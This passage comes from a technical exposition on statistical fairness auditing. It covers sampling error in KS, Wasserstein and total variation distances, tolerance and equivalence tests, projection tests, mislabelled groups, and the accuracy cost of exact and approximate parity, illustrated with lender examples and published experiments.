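Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of cutoffs can hide disparities elsewhere and that an organisation could use the method to comply only superficially. They recommend publishing the cutoffs and levels, repeating the analysis with alternatives, and checking errors and subgroups separately. A lender that expects to move its cutoff between 0.7 and 0.9 can require parity across that interval. Another version of their method approximates this with a grid of cutoffs inside the interval.

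## Estimating the distance and testing for parity

An auditor can only estimate the distance between two groups' distributions from a sample of people. How far the estimate can be from the true distance depends on the sample size and on which distance the auditor uses.

### Sampling error in KS and Wasserstein distances

To estimate KS, the auditor plots each group's empirical CDF, which is the CDF of the sample, and takes the largest gap between the two curves. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in each curve. For a sample of n people from any distribution, the probability that the empirical CDF is more than y away from the true one at one or more scores is at most 2e^(−2ny²). Allowing a 2.5% chance of failure for each group gives y = 1.48/√n. The probability that both curves are within these limits is then at least 95%, and when they are, the measured KS is off by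 at most the sum of the two groups' values of y.

*One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) proves a tighter limit. The two errors add up fully only if one sample's CDF is too high and the other's too low, so the worst case is rarer than the simple sum suggests. The table gives the largest error in KS at 95% confidence.

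| People per group | Sum of two bands | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If the lender measures a KS of 0.2 on 1,000 people per group, the true value is between about 0.13 and 0.27. When the groups differ in size, most of the error comes from the smaller one. With 10,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, the bands sum to 0.16, almost all of it from the group of 100. Charpentier and colleagues use the same inequality for their constraints at chosen cutoffs, where the error also shrinks with the square root of each group's size.

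The measured KS also tends to be too high when the true KS is small, because chance gaps in either direction count. Two samples of 100 from the same continuous distribution have an average KS of 0.12, and two samples of 1,000 average 0.04.

The estimate of the order-1 Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the area between the two empirical CDFs. For scores between 0 and 1, its error also cannot exceed the sum of the bands, and is usually well below it because the gaps due to chance vary along the scale. This limit does not apply to prices. In the earlier example where 1% of a group pays €1,000 more, W₁ is €10, but a sample of 100 people from that group contains none of the 1% about 37% of the time, and the estimated distance is then zero.

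### Total variation and the width of the bins

TV is much harder to estimate than KS. Two samples of continuous scores have no value in common, so the TV distance between them is 1 even if the auditor draws both from the same group.

The usual remedy is to sort the scores into bins, or to smooth each sample into a curve by replacing every score with a small bump. Both methods require choosing a width. Wide bins can hide real differences, since grouping can lower TV, while narrow bins bring back the original problem. The table shows roughly what the auditor would measure on average if both groups' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the true TV was 0.

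| Number of bins | 100 people per group | 1,000 per group | 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

With 100 bins and 1,000 people per group, a perfectly fair predictor would fail a TV tolerance of 0.1.

Education researchers have studied this choice for a metric called the model absolute density distance, or MADD. *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, by Verger, Fan and colleagues, applies it to models that predict whether students will pass a course. They divide the score range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, calculate the share of each group's scores that falls in each bin, and add up the absolute differences between the groups. MADD therefore runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the TV between the groups' binned scores.

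They call the width of a bin the bandwidth. For smooth distributions, they prove that the error is smallest when the bandwidth is of the order of ((√n₀ + √n₁)/√(n₀n₁))^(2/3), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. That expression is about 0.07 for 10,000 people per group and 0.16 for 1,000. The theorem leaves a constant unknown, so their algorithm calculates MADD for many bandwidths and looks for the range in which the result changes least. On simulated data with 10,000 scores per group, it selected bandwidths from 0.007 to 0.040, or roughly 25 to 140 bins, with an average MADD of 1.19, which matched the true distance.

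The simulated groups were very different, with a TV of about 0.6, which makes the distance easier to estimate. When one group clearly has more people in a bin, chance errors in the difference mostly cancel. When the groups are nearly the same, every chance difference adds to the total. If both groups' scores had followed the same uniform distribution, the measured TV would have risen from about 0.03 to 0.07 over the same range of bins, and an auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 would have passed or failed the predictor depending on the bin width.

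Verger and colleagues also recalculated their earlier results for one Open University course, which they had obtained with a fixed bandwidth of 0.01. The MADD stayed the same for 7 of the 12 combinations of model and student characteristic, and changed by 0.026 on average for the other 5. The decision tree and nearest-neighbour models give only a few distinct probabilities, so the bandwidth hardly affects their MADD.

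A lender that uses its scores only in fixed bands can use those bands as the bins, so it doesn't have to choose them. The estimate then compares the groups by score band, which determines the lender's decisions.

### Testing whether two distributions are identical

A measured distance can be used to test whether the groups' distributions are identical or, separately, whether they differ by at most ε. Most tests are for exact equality.

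The two-sample KS test checks whether the measured gap is larger than chance could plausibly produce if the two distributions were the same. With n and m people in the groups, it rejects equality at the 5% level when the measured KS distance exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). This threshold is a large-sample approximation. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, proved that a bound of the same form as the one-sample inequality holds for equal groups with at least 458 people each. For smaller groups, the bound needs a slightly larger constant.

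The threshold is 0.19 with 100 people per group, 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.006 with 100,000, so the test can fail to detect a large gap in a small sample. Suppose a lender approves 30 of 100 sampled applicants from one group and 15 of 100 from the other, and the gap is no larger at any other cutoff. The KS distance is 0.15, so the test does not reject equality, although one group's approval rate is twice the other's. With 100,000 people per group, a difference of 0.7 percentage points at a single cutoff is enough to reject equality, though few people would call that difference unfair.

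The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak in small samples partly because it checks every cutoff at once. A standard test of the two approval rates, 30% and 15%, gives a p-value of about 0.01. An auditor who knows the lender's cutoff, and who chose it before seeing the data, should therefore test that cutoff directly.

### Testing against a tolerance

Anyone who has set a tolerance needs a test that compares the disparity with that tolerance rather than with zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that many methods use zero disparity as the benchmark, while auditors often want to know whether a disparity is large enough to be unacceptable. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that rely on a fixed dataset and a hypothesis of exact equality, and develops a test that compares the disparity with a tolerance as the model's outputs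 arrive.

The error limits above give a simple test for KS. If the measured KS plus the limit is at most ε, the data show that the predictor meets the tolerance. If the measured KS minus the limit is above ε, the data show that it does not. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive. The table uses Underwood and Paillusson's limit and a tolerance of 0.05.

| People per group | KS test rejects equality above | Data show KS ≤ 0.05 if measured KS is at most | Data show KS > 0.05 if measured KS is above |
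|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | never | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | never | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.057 |

With 100,000 people per group, the ordinary test rejects equality at a measured KS distance of 0.02, even though the data show that the predictor is within the tolerance. With 1,000 people per group, even a measured distance of zero would not show that the predictor is within the tolerance. Checking one known cutoff takes less data. If a lender approves about 30% of each group, 1,000 people per group are enough to show that the approval rates differ by less than 5 points, as long as the measured gap is below about 1.6 points.

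The inconclusive cases make it important to decide who bears the burden of proof. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) puts it on the company, using equivalence testing, a method from 1987. The null hypothesis is that the disparity equals or exceeds the tolerance, so a pricing model passes only when there is enough evidence that the disparity is smaller. The test sets one limit on the ratio between groups and another on the gap in dollars. With a ratio tolerance of 0.8, the whole confidence interval for the ratio has to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. A larger sample narrows the interval, so it helps a fair company pass instead of exposing it to rejection over a trivial gap. But a small company can fail simply because it has too few customers.

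For yes/no decisions, *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests the hypothesis that the difference between a group's selection rate and everyone else's lies between −ε and ε, so the auditor must show that the difference exceeds the tolerance. A false rejection is most likely when the true difference is exactly ε in size. In that case, the measured difference falls inside the tolerance in about half of all samples, and the test statistic is zero. Otherwise, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable). The 5% threshold is therefore 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84.

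This arrangement suits an accusation of discrimination, where a false alarm does real damage. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* recommends a more sensitive test for early screening, when missing a serious disparity may do more harm than an extra warning.

These tests concern selection rates or average prices, but tests of closeness also exist for whole distributions. For example, *On approximate validation of models* (2019) uses the KS distance to test whether data are close to a statistical model when an exact fit is unrealistic.

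### The least change that would make a model fair

A projection test computes the smallest change to the sample that would make the model satisfy a fairness criterion, and rejects fairness if that change is larger than chance would explain. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (2020) introduced the approach for classifiers, and Li and colleagues extended it to numerical predictions.

The test uses a sample of N people, each with features, a group and an outcome. The statistic T is the squared Wasserstein distance from this sample to the nearest distribution under which the model would be fair. This distance depends on how far people must be moved to turn the sample into the fair distribution, where moving a person means changing their features and possibly their outcome. Changing someone's group counts as an infinite distance, so nobody switches groups.

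For a linear model and the equal mean criterion, Li and colleagues give a closed formula, which simplifies to

T = p₀p₁D² / ‖ρ‖²

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares, D is the gap in mean scores, and ‖ρ‖ is the most the score can change when the features move by one unit. Suppose two equally large groups have mean scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and ‖ρ‖ is 0.2. The cheapest repair moves everyone in the first group 0.25 units in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and everyone in the second group 0.25 units the opposite way. Both means are then 0.55, and T is 0.25², or 0.0625.

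If the model is fair, N × T follows, in large samples, a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, multiplied by a constant θ. The test therefore rejects at the 5% level when N × T/θ is above 3.84. The constant adjusts for how much the scores vary and how strongly they respond to the features. In the linear case the features cancel out, leaving

N × T/θ = D² / (σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁)

where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of the groups' scores. This is the squared gap in means divided by its squared standard error, the same quantity as in Welch's t-test, a textbook test for comparing two means with unequal variances. For the simplest criterion, then, the projection adds nothing to the decision to reject.

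Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, acknowledge that a Welch test or a permutation test could handle one criterion and two groups, but a projection can test several criteria or groups together. It also produces the nearest fair distribution, which an auditor can use to see what would have to change. Si and colleagues work with yes/no classifiers, where a tiny move across the cutoff can flip a decision. They handle this with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and add a version with a tolerance.

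### Li and colleagues' experiments

Li and colleagues compared their projection test with a permutation test, using simulated data, a linear model and the equal mean criterion. They varied the total sample from 40 to 160 people and ran 100 trials for each setting. The two tests detected unfair models equally well when the sample was above about 130 people or the gap was large, and the permutation test did slightly better otherwise. The projection test took 2.66 seconds per experiment on average, compared with 35.92 seconds for the permutation test.

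They also report that their test had higher specificity, meaning that it passed a larger share of fair models, at every significance level. This is a mixed advantage, because a test at the 5% level should pass 95% of fair models, as a permutation test does by design when the groups' distributions are identical. A test that passes more rejects fair models less often than its stated level, which would also explain its lower power in small samples. One possible cause is the shortcut that Li and colleagues give for estimating θ in the linear case, which uses the average squared score instead of the variance required by the theory. For scores like those of the lender's groups A and B, this would make θ about four times too large, so the gap in means would have to be about twice as large for the test to reject.

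Their first case study used data on Portuguese secondary school students, with 649 observations and final grades from 0 to 20. They trained six models to predict grades in mathematics and Portuguese without using gender or earlier grades as inputs, then tested whether the mean prediction was the same for girls and boys. Three of the models were support vector regressions (SVR), which can fit straight or curved relationships.

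| Model | Mathematics: gap in points | p-value | Portuguese: gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.09 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Lasso | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Ridge | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| SVR, linear | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| SVR, radial | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.25 | below 0.005 |
| SVR, polynomial | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.32 | below 0.005 |

A positive gap means that girls had the higher predictions. The difference was significant for every model in Portuguese and for none in mathematics, even though gender was not a feature. But the lasso model's gap in Portuguese is only 0.07 points out of 20, smaller than several of the nonsignificant gaps in mathematics. The p-value depends on how much the predictions vary as well as on the gap, so it is a poor guide to whether a gap matters. All six models would have met a tolerance of, say, half a point in both subjects,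 at least on the measured gaps.

Li and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the models were more accurate in Portuguese. But comparing two school subjects does not show that a fairer model of Portuguese grades would be less accurate.

The second study used 506 areas around Boston, with the median house price as the outcome. The groups were areas with high and low levels of nitric oxide pollution, and the model was a linear regression without the pollution variable. Li and colleagues split the areas at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of pollution in turn. The tests rejected parity at every split, with p-values between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻¹¹ for equal means and below 10⁻⁸⁴ for equal squared error. Li and colleagues stress that fairness here has only a statistical meaning, since a house in a polluted area may simply be worth less.

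Li and colleagues then used the projection to ask which features would have to change for the mean predictions to be equal. The share of residents with low socioeconomic status came first by a wide margin, followed by distance to employment centres, closeness to the Charles River and access to highways. They describe these as the main contributors to the unfairness, but their formula does not support this, because it moves each feature in proportion to its coefficient in the model, regardless of how much the two kinds of area differ in that feature. The features are therefore ranked by their coefficients, and any other way of dividing the areas would give the same order.

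### Projection tests for whole distributions

Li and colleagues' restriction to mean-based criteria makes the results easier to interpret and simplifies the mathematics. Equal means is a single equation, so the search over all fair distributions reduces to finding the best value of one number. Statistical parity requires an equation for every cutoff. Li and colleagues' theory also assumes smooth changes, but whether a person passes a cutoff jumps between yes and no as their features change.

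Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, propose a projection test for a distribution-based criterion with a tolerance. The test checks whether the average gap in selection rates over all cutoffs, which is W₁, is at most ε and whether the decisions produce an average benefit of at least r. A rejection does not show which requirement failed. In their simulated pricing problem, raising r while keeping ε at 0.01 increased the test statistic substantially. The rejection threshold comes from an upper bound on the statistic's distribution, so in large samples the test rejects a model that meets both requirements at most 5% of the time, and possibly much less often.

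Their criterion also differs from statistical parity because it compares the scores that people would get as members of each group, using the same population of features for both. A score that ignores group membership therefore passes automatically, even if its distributions in the two groups are far apart. An audit based on this criterion can detect a model that treats the same features differently by group, but not disparities that come through the features.

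### Errors in the group labels

All these methods assume that the auditor knows everyone's group. But an auditor may have to infer it from a postcode, and survey respondents may hide their religion or sexual orientation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, work out how far such errors can mislead the auditor.

Let γ be the TV distance between the distribution of features and outcomes among a group's true members and the distribution among the people labelled as members. If a yes/no classifier satisfies a criterion such as statistical parity for the labelled groups, the TV guarantee for yes/no rules means that it violates the criterion for the true groups by at most γ.

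Measuring γ directly requires the true labels. However, if the labelling errors leave a group's size unchanged, γ is at most the share of its true members who have the wrong label. An auditor can estimate that share from a smaller dataset that contains both the true and the assigned labels, or from census figures on how often inferring a person's group from their postcode gives the wrong label.

Suppose two groups are equally large and 10% of each has the wrong label. Even if the labelled groups have equal selection rates, each group's true rate can differ from the pooled rate by up to 10 points, so the true rates can be 20 points apart. This happens if the lender approves every member of group A whom the auditor has labelled B, and no member of group B labelled A. Similarly, by the triangle inequality, the true KS or TV distance is at most the measured distance plus the two groups' γ values.

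That is the worst case. If the errors are unrelated to the scores within each true group, they mix the two distributions and make the groups look more alike. With 10% errors in two equal groups, the distance is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a true KS of 0.2 appears as 0.16. An auditor who wants a true KS of at most 0.1 can then apply a tolerance of 0.08 to the labelled groups. Wang, Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tightening the tolerance in this way is enough when there are two groups.

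They also propose two methods for training a classifier to satisfy the criterion for the true groups. One requires the criterion to hold for every distribution within a TV distance of γ from the labelled group's, which is safe but can be too cautious. The other uses the probability of each kind of labelling error. It needs more information but can account for a known bias, such as survey respondents preferring a socially acceptable answer.

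Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce this problem. With 10,000 people per group, sampling error in KS is about 0.02, while a 10% error rate in the group labels can hide a gap of up to 0.2. Small groups are affected most. If group A makes up 90% of the population and equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction, a 2% error rate in group A means an 18% error rate in group B.

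## The cost in accuracy of exact and approximate parity

If a predictor exceeds its tolerance, correcting it means changing its scores, which usually makes them less accurate. With squared error, the loss in accuracy depends on how far the scores have to move, so it follows directly from the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions.

### The most accurate predictor under exact parity

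Let f*(x, a) be the average outcome among people in group a with features x. For the lender, this is the true probability of repayment, and the lender's scores already equal it. The expected squared error of any predictor g splits into two parts:

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − f*)²] + E[(g − f*)²]

The first part is noise that no predictor can remove. The second is the average squared distance between the new scores and f*. The most accurate predictor with statistical parity therefore gives every group the same distribution while moving scores as little as possible from f*. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues derived this predictor in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020), as did Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, independently, in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020).

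Suppose first that the developer has already chosen the common distribution. The way to move a group's scores to it with the least total squared change is to keep the group's members in order. If someone with a lower original score got a higher new score than another member, swapping their new scores would reduce the total. Each person should therefore get the score in the common distribution that matches their rank within the group.

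The developer then has to choose the new score q at each rank. If the groups' original scores at that rank are Q_A and Q_B, and group A's share of the population is w, the cost at that rank is

w(q − Q_A)² + (1 − w)(q − Q_B)².

This is smallest when q is the weighted average wQ_A + (1 − w)Q_B. Both quantile functions rise with rank, so their average does too, and the new scores form a valid distribution.

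To score someone, the developer finds the person's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and returns the average of those scores, weighted by group size. This adds a squared error of w(1 − w)(Q_A − Q_B)² at each rank. The average over all ranks is U, the measure of unfairness that Chzhen and Schreuder use, so exact parity adds squared error equal to the unconstrained predictor's unfairness. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) builds on this result to find accurate predictors under causal fairness criteria.

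### The lender under exact parity

The table applies the method to the lender, with equally large groups.

| Tenth of the group, from the bottom | Score in group A | Score in group B | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4th | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7th | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 8th and 9th | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
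| 10th | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Scores move by 0.1 in six of the ten tenths and stay the same in the other four, which adds 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 to the mean squared error. The lender's mean squared error, averaged over the two groups, was 0.174, so parity raises it by about 3.4%.

The method has to separate the many applicants who share a score. The 40% of group A who score 0.5 fill four tenths of the group's ranking, so a quarter of them must get 0.4, half 0.5 and a quarter 0.6. Their scores are identical, so the lender has to separate them at random. Chzhen and colleagues do this by adding a tiny random number, such as one between −0.00001 and 0.00001, to every score before ranking. Two applicants with identical features can then end up with scores 0.2 apart.

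The lender loses more than the squared error suggests. If a good loan earns 1 and a default costs 6, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 6/7. At that cutoff, it used to approve 10% of group A and 30% of group B, but now it approves 10% of each. Two thirds of the people in group B who scored 0.9 now score 0.8 and are rejected, although 90% of them would repay. Each loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying earns 0.3 on average, so the lender's expected profit halves.

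No other common approval rate would do better. To approve more of group B, the lender would have to approve equally many people in group A who have only a 70% chance of repaying, and each of those loans would lose 1.1 on average. Group A gains nothing from the change at this cutoff, so the change is levelling down.

Chzhen and colleagues' method adjusts a finished predictor using only the features and groups of a sample of people, without outcome data. They prove that the expected KS distance between two groups' new scores is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the size of the smaller group's sample, however bad the original predictor is. With 1,000 people in the smaller group, the bound is 0.19, barely below the lender's original KS of 0.2. With 10,000, it is 0.06.

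### Who moves: weights, losses and matches

The group weights determine which group's scores move further. Chzhen and colleagues use the example of salaries, with f* as the current market salary. If 20% of workers belong to a minority, and at some rank the market pays €40,000 to a minority worker and €50,000 to a majority worker, both would get €48,000 under parity. They point out that such a pair would cost €6,000 more than before. But there are four majority workers for each minority worker, and their losses of €2,000 each offset the minority worker's €8,000 raise, so the total payroll stays the same. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the total is preserved in general when the weights are the groups' shares.

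The groups can also be weighted differently. With equal weights, everyone at this rank would get €45,000. With weights inversely proportional to group size, everyone would get €42,000, which moves the majority most of the way to the minority's pay. Both choices reduce the payroll in this example. Whatever the weights, the method never reverses the order of two people in the same group.

In January 2026, Feng and colleagues extended the result to losses other than squared error. They assume that the outcome depends on the features and group only through f*, and that the best prediction increases with f*. Under these assumptions, the best common score at each rank minimizes the expected loss averaged over the groups, weighted by size.

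- **Squared error, and log loss for probabilities.** The best score is the weighted average, as before.
- **Poisson loss for counts.** It is the weighted average of the groups' expected counts.
- **Absolute error.** It is the median outcome among everyone at that rank, in all groups together. If actual salaries were always close to the market rate, the common salary in the example would be close to €50,000, because 80% of workers at that rank earn about that much.

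A developer who minimises absolute error may therefore move the minority's scores nearly all the way to the majority's, and the majority's hardly at all. For many losses, including the pinball loss used to predict a chosen quantile of the outcome, there is no formula for the best score. Feng and colleagues' method learns the best score from data as a function of rank.

Matching people by rank loses the least accuracy, but Kim and colleagues propose letting the developer choose a different match in advance. Matching people on their features treats subsets of the groups more equally. Matching on both features and outcomes gives better predictions and comes closer to equalized odds. Neither of these matches is designed to give the best trade-off between accuracy and parity.

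### A tolerance relative to the original unfairness

Chzhen and Schreuder's relative tolerance requires a predictor's unfairness U to be at most a share α of the unconstrained predictor's. They prove that the most accurate predictor that meets it is a weighted average of two predictors:

f_α = √α × f* + (1 − √α) × f_0

Here f_0 is the best predictor under exact parity. Each person's score moves towards its value under f_0 until a fraction √α of the distance remains. The unfairness U is a squared distance, so it falls to α times its original value. The added error is also a squared distance, but it depends on how far the scores have moved, so it is (1 − √α)² times the error that exact parity adds.

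| Share of unfairness that remains (α) | Share of the W₂ distance that remains | Added error, relative to exact parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 8.6% |

Squared error rises steeply near exact parity. Leaving 1% of the unfairness in place avoids 19% of the increase that exact parity would cause, and leaving half the unfairness avoids more than 91%. For the lender, halving the unfairness adds only about 0.0005 to the squared error.

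These figures overstate the improvement because U is a squared distance. At α = 0.5, the W₂ distance between the groups is still 71% of its original value. An applicant in group B who would move from 0.9 to 0.8 under exact parity moves only to 0.87, which is still above the lender's cutoff of 6/7. The lender therefore still approves 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and the KS distance stays at 0.2.

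Chzhen and Schreuder prefer α to a tolerance ε in KS or TV partly because α is easier to interpret. It is also more practical, because once a developer has estimated U for the unconstrained predictor, the formula gives the loss in accuracy for every α. KS and TV have no such formula because they don't measure how far scores move, and squared error depends on that distance.

The main argument for an absolute bound is that it limits the harm itself, while a relative one allows more unfairness in a worse predictor. An absolute bound therefore suits a regulator, and a relative tolerance is more useful to developers who want to know how much accuracy they will lose with the next improvement in fairness.

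Some developers add a penalty of λ × U to the squared error instead of setting a limit on the unfairness U. Chzhen and Schreuder show that the penalty gives the same predictors as the limit, with α = 1/(1 + λ)², so a penalty with λ = 1 leaves a quarter of the unfairness.

Chzhen and Schreuder prove that, however large the sample, a method that reliably meets the tolerance cannot guarantee an added error below (1 − √α)² times U. With limited data, the developer also has to aim for less than α, because a method that aims for exactly α would often exceed it.

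### Absolute tolerances and who keeps a gap

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues worked out the most accurate predictor when the Wasserstein distance between two groups may be at most ε. At each rank, the added squared error is the squared change in the groups' weighted average score, plus w(1 − w) times the squared change in the gap between them, where w is group A's weight. Changing the average adds error without bringing the groups closer, so the best predictor keeps the average fixed and only reduces the gaps. If the new gap at some rank is Δ, group A's score is the average plus (1 − w)Δ, and group B's is the average minus wΔ.

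The order of the distance determines how the gaps shrink:

- **Order 1.** Subtract the same amount from every gap, and close any gap smaller than that amount.
- **Order 2.** Multiply every gap by the same factor.
- **Order infinity.** Cut every gap larger than ε down to ε, and leave the others alone.

Suppose two groups are the same size, the gaps in the four quarters of the ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and ε is 2.

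| | Bottom quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Top quarter | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gaps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Order 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Order 2 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 3.75 | 2.8 |
| Order infinity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Exact parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |

The choice of distance affects where gaps remain. Order 1 gives the bottom half exact parity but leaves the top quarter with three quarters of its gap. Order infinity removes most of the gap at the top and leaves the bottom half's gap unchanged.

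A tolerance of 2 is strictest for order infinity, which explains part of the difference in added error. But the pattern remains when each rule may add only 1.1 to the squared error. Order 2 then leaves gaps of about 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 6.1, and order infinity leaves 1, 2, 3 and 5.8. If the gaps are differences in pay, a regulator worried about low earners would prefer order 1, and one worried about the largest gaps would prefer order infinity.

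For the lender, the three rules give the same result when they add the same error, because every gap is either 0 or 0.2 in size. With two groups, the order-2 rule gives the same predictors as Chzhen and Schreuder's relative tolerance when √α equals ε divided by the original W₂, so an auditor can convert one tolerance into the other.

These formulas hold for two groups and squared error. With more groups, the order-infinity rule is still simple under squared error and requires all the groups' scores at a given rank to fit into one interval of width ε. For the other two orders, Wang and colleagues compute the scores numerically.

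### Experiments from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on simulated data, using random forests, 2,000 people per run and 50 runs. In one simulation, two equally large groups had average outcomes of 1 and 3. The theory predicts that exact parity adds about 1 to the squared error and that a tolerance of half the original W₂ adds about a quarter as much. The experiment also gave a ratio of about a quarter. In another simulation, one group had an extra advantage among its highest scorers, and using order infinity left 62% of the ranks unchanged in a typical run.

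In one simulation, three groups made up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population and had average outcomes of 1, 3 and 5. Exact parity raised the squared error on new data from 1.14 to 3.67. A tolerance of half the largest original gap between groups raised it only to 1.78, but the smallest group's scores moved almost three times as far as the largest group's. The middle group was already within this tolerance of both other groups.

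They also predicted the logarithm of income, using data on 207,019 working adults in California from the 2018 American Community Survey. They trained a model on 40% of the records with nine features, including education, occupation, weekly hours and sex, but not race. They set the adjustment on another 30% and tested it on the rest.

| | White and non-white | White, Black and Asian |
|---|---|---|
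| Records | 207,019 | 172,850 |
| Largest W₂ gap before adjustment | 0.190 | 0.279 |
| Fall in that gap, aiming for exact parity | More than 90% | 71% |
| Fall in R², the share of variance that the model explains | 0.0078 | 0.0099 |

Predicted incomes at the same rank originally differed by roughly 20% between white and non-white adults. Removing almost all of this gap reduced the R² of 0.582 by 1.3% of its value. A tolerance of about half the original gap recovered 61% of that loss. The formula predicts 73%, but part of the measured loss came from the way the method converts scores to ranks, not from the tolerance. Excluding that part, the recovered share is about 69%.

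Orders 1 and 2 gave almost identical results, as expected when the gap is similar at every rank, because subtracting a constant and multiplying by a factor then have much the same effect. The gap appears to have been similar across ranks, since the two distances before adjustment were close, at 0.187 and 0.190.

With three groups, the largest gap at every tolerance was between Black and Asian adults. An audit that compared each group only with white adults, who made up about three quarters of the sample, would have missed it. These results come from a single split of the data, without survey weights. Wang and colleagues also entered categories such as occupation as plain numbers, which may have made the model worse.

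Parity can reduce accuracy more when a decision depends on a cutoff. In Wang and colleagues' simulated yes/no task with 4,000 people, the unadjusted model classified 76.7% of people correctly. Reducing the largest gap between the groups by 35% lowered accuracy to 74.6%, and aiming for exact parity lowered it to 70.2%.

Feng and colleagues measured KS in three experiments. Besides Communities and Crime, they used a survey of 12,766 older Americans to predict how many daily activities a person needs help with. The groups were married and unmarried people. Over 100 random splits, their method gave a better balance between loss and KS than ordinary Poisson regression.

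Their third experiment was a simulation with many extreme outcomes. They trained on 500 simulated people, tested on 10,000 and repeated this 200 times, using a loss that gives large errors less weight than squared error does. One group's average outcome was higher by either 1 or 5, which gives the best unconstrained predictor a KS distance of about 0.09 or 0.41. Under squared error, exact parity would then raise the total error by about 0.3% or 7%, because the increase grows with the square of the difference in averages. Feng and colleagues' method reduced the disparity in both cases, and the loss rose more when the difference was 5.

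Chzhen and colleagues' tests from 2020 are older but give both measures. The figures below are for random forests, averaged over 30 random splits.

| Dataset | Squared error, unadjusted | KS, unadjusted | Squared error, with parity | KS, with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Law School | 0.046 | 0.11 | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| Survey of US youth | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.070 | 0.03 |
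| Portuguese students | 3.59 | 0.45 | 4.18 | 0.02 |
| One university | 1.31 | 0.10 | 1.49 | 0.01 |

The error rose by between 14% and 65%. Agarwal and colleagues' 2019 algorithm, applied to the same forests, had a lower error and a higher KS distance on every dataset.

The increase for Law School is too large for the theory to explain easily. Grades there run from 0 to 1, so a KS of 0.11 means that predictions at the same rank in the two groups differ by at most 0.11 on average. An added error of 0.018 would require a W₂ of at least 0.27, which is possible only if a few ranks had very large gaps. So some of the increase probably comes from how the researchers estimated and tuned the models. In an experiment by Zhao on the same dataset, training a neural network with a Wasserstein penalty cut KS from 0.30 to 0.05 and raised the overall error only from 0.034 to 0.035.

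### Lower bounds when outcomes differ between groups

Zhao's bounds apply to any algorithm that satisfies statistical parity. The two groups' errors must add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between their outcome distributions, with W₁ used for mean absolute error and W₂ for root-mean-square error.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Each group's error is at least the distance between its outcome distribution and its prediction distribution. Under exact parity, both groups have the same prediction distribution, so their errors must add up to at least the distance between their outcome distributions. If parity holds only within a tolerance ε, the prediction distributions can differ by up to ε, so the errors must add up to at least that distance minus ε. This bound is informative when outcomes are easy to predict. For noisy outcomes, Zhao instead bounds the avoidable part of the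 error, but that bound also subtracts twice the errors of the best unconstrained predictors. For the lender, the result is negative and therefore uninformative.

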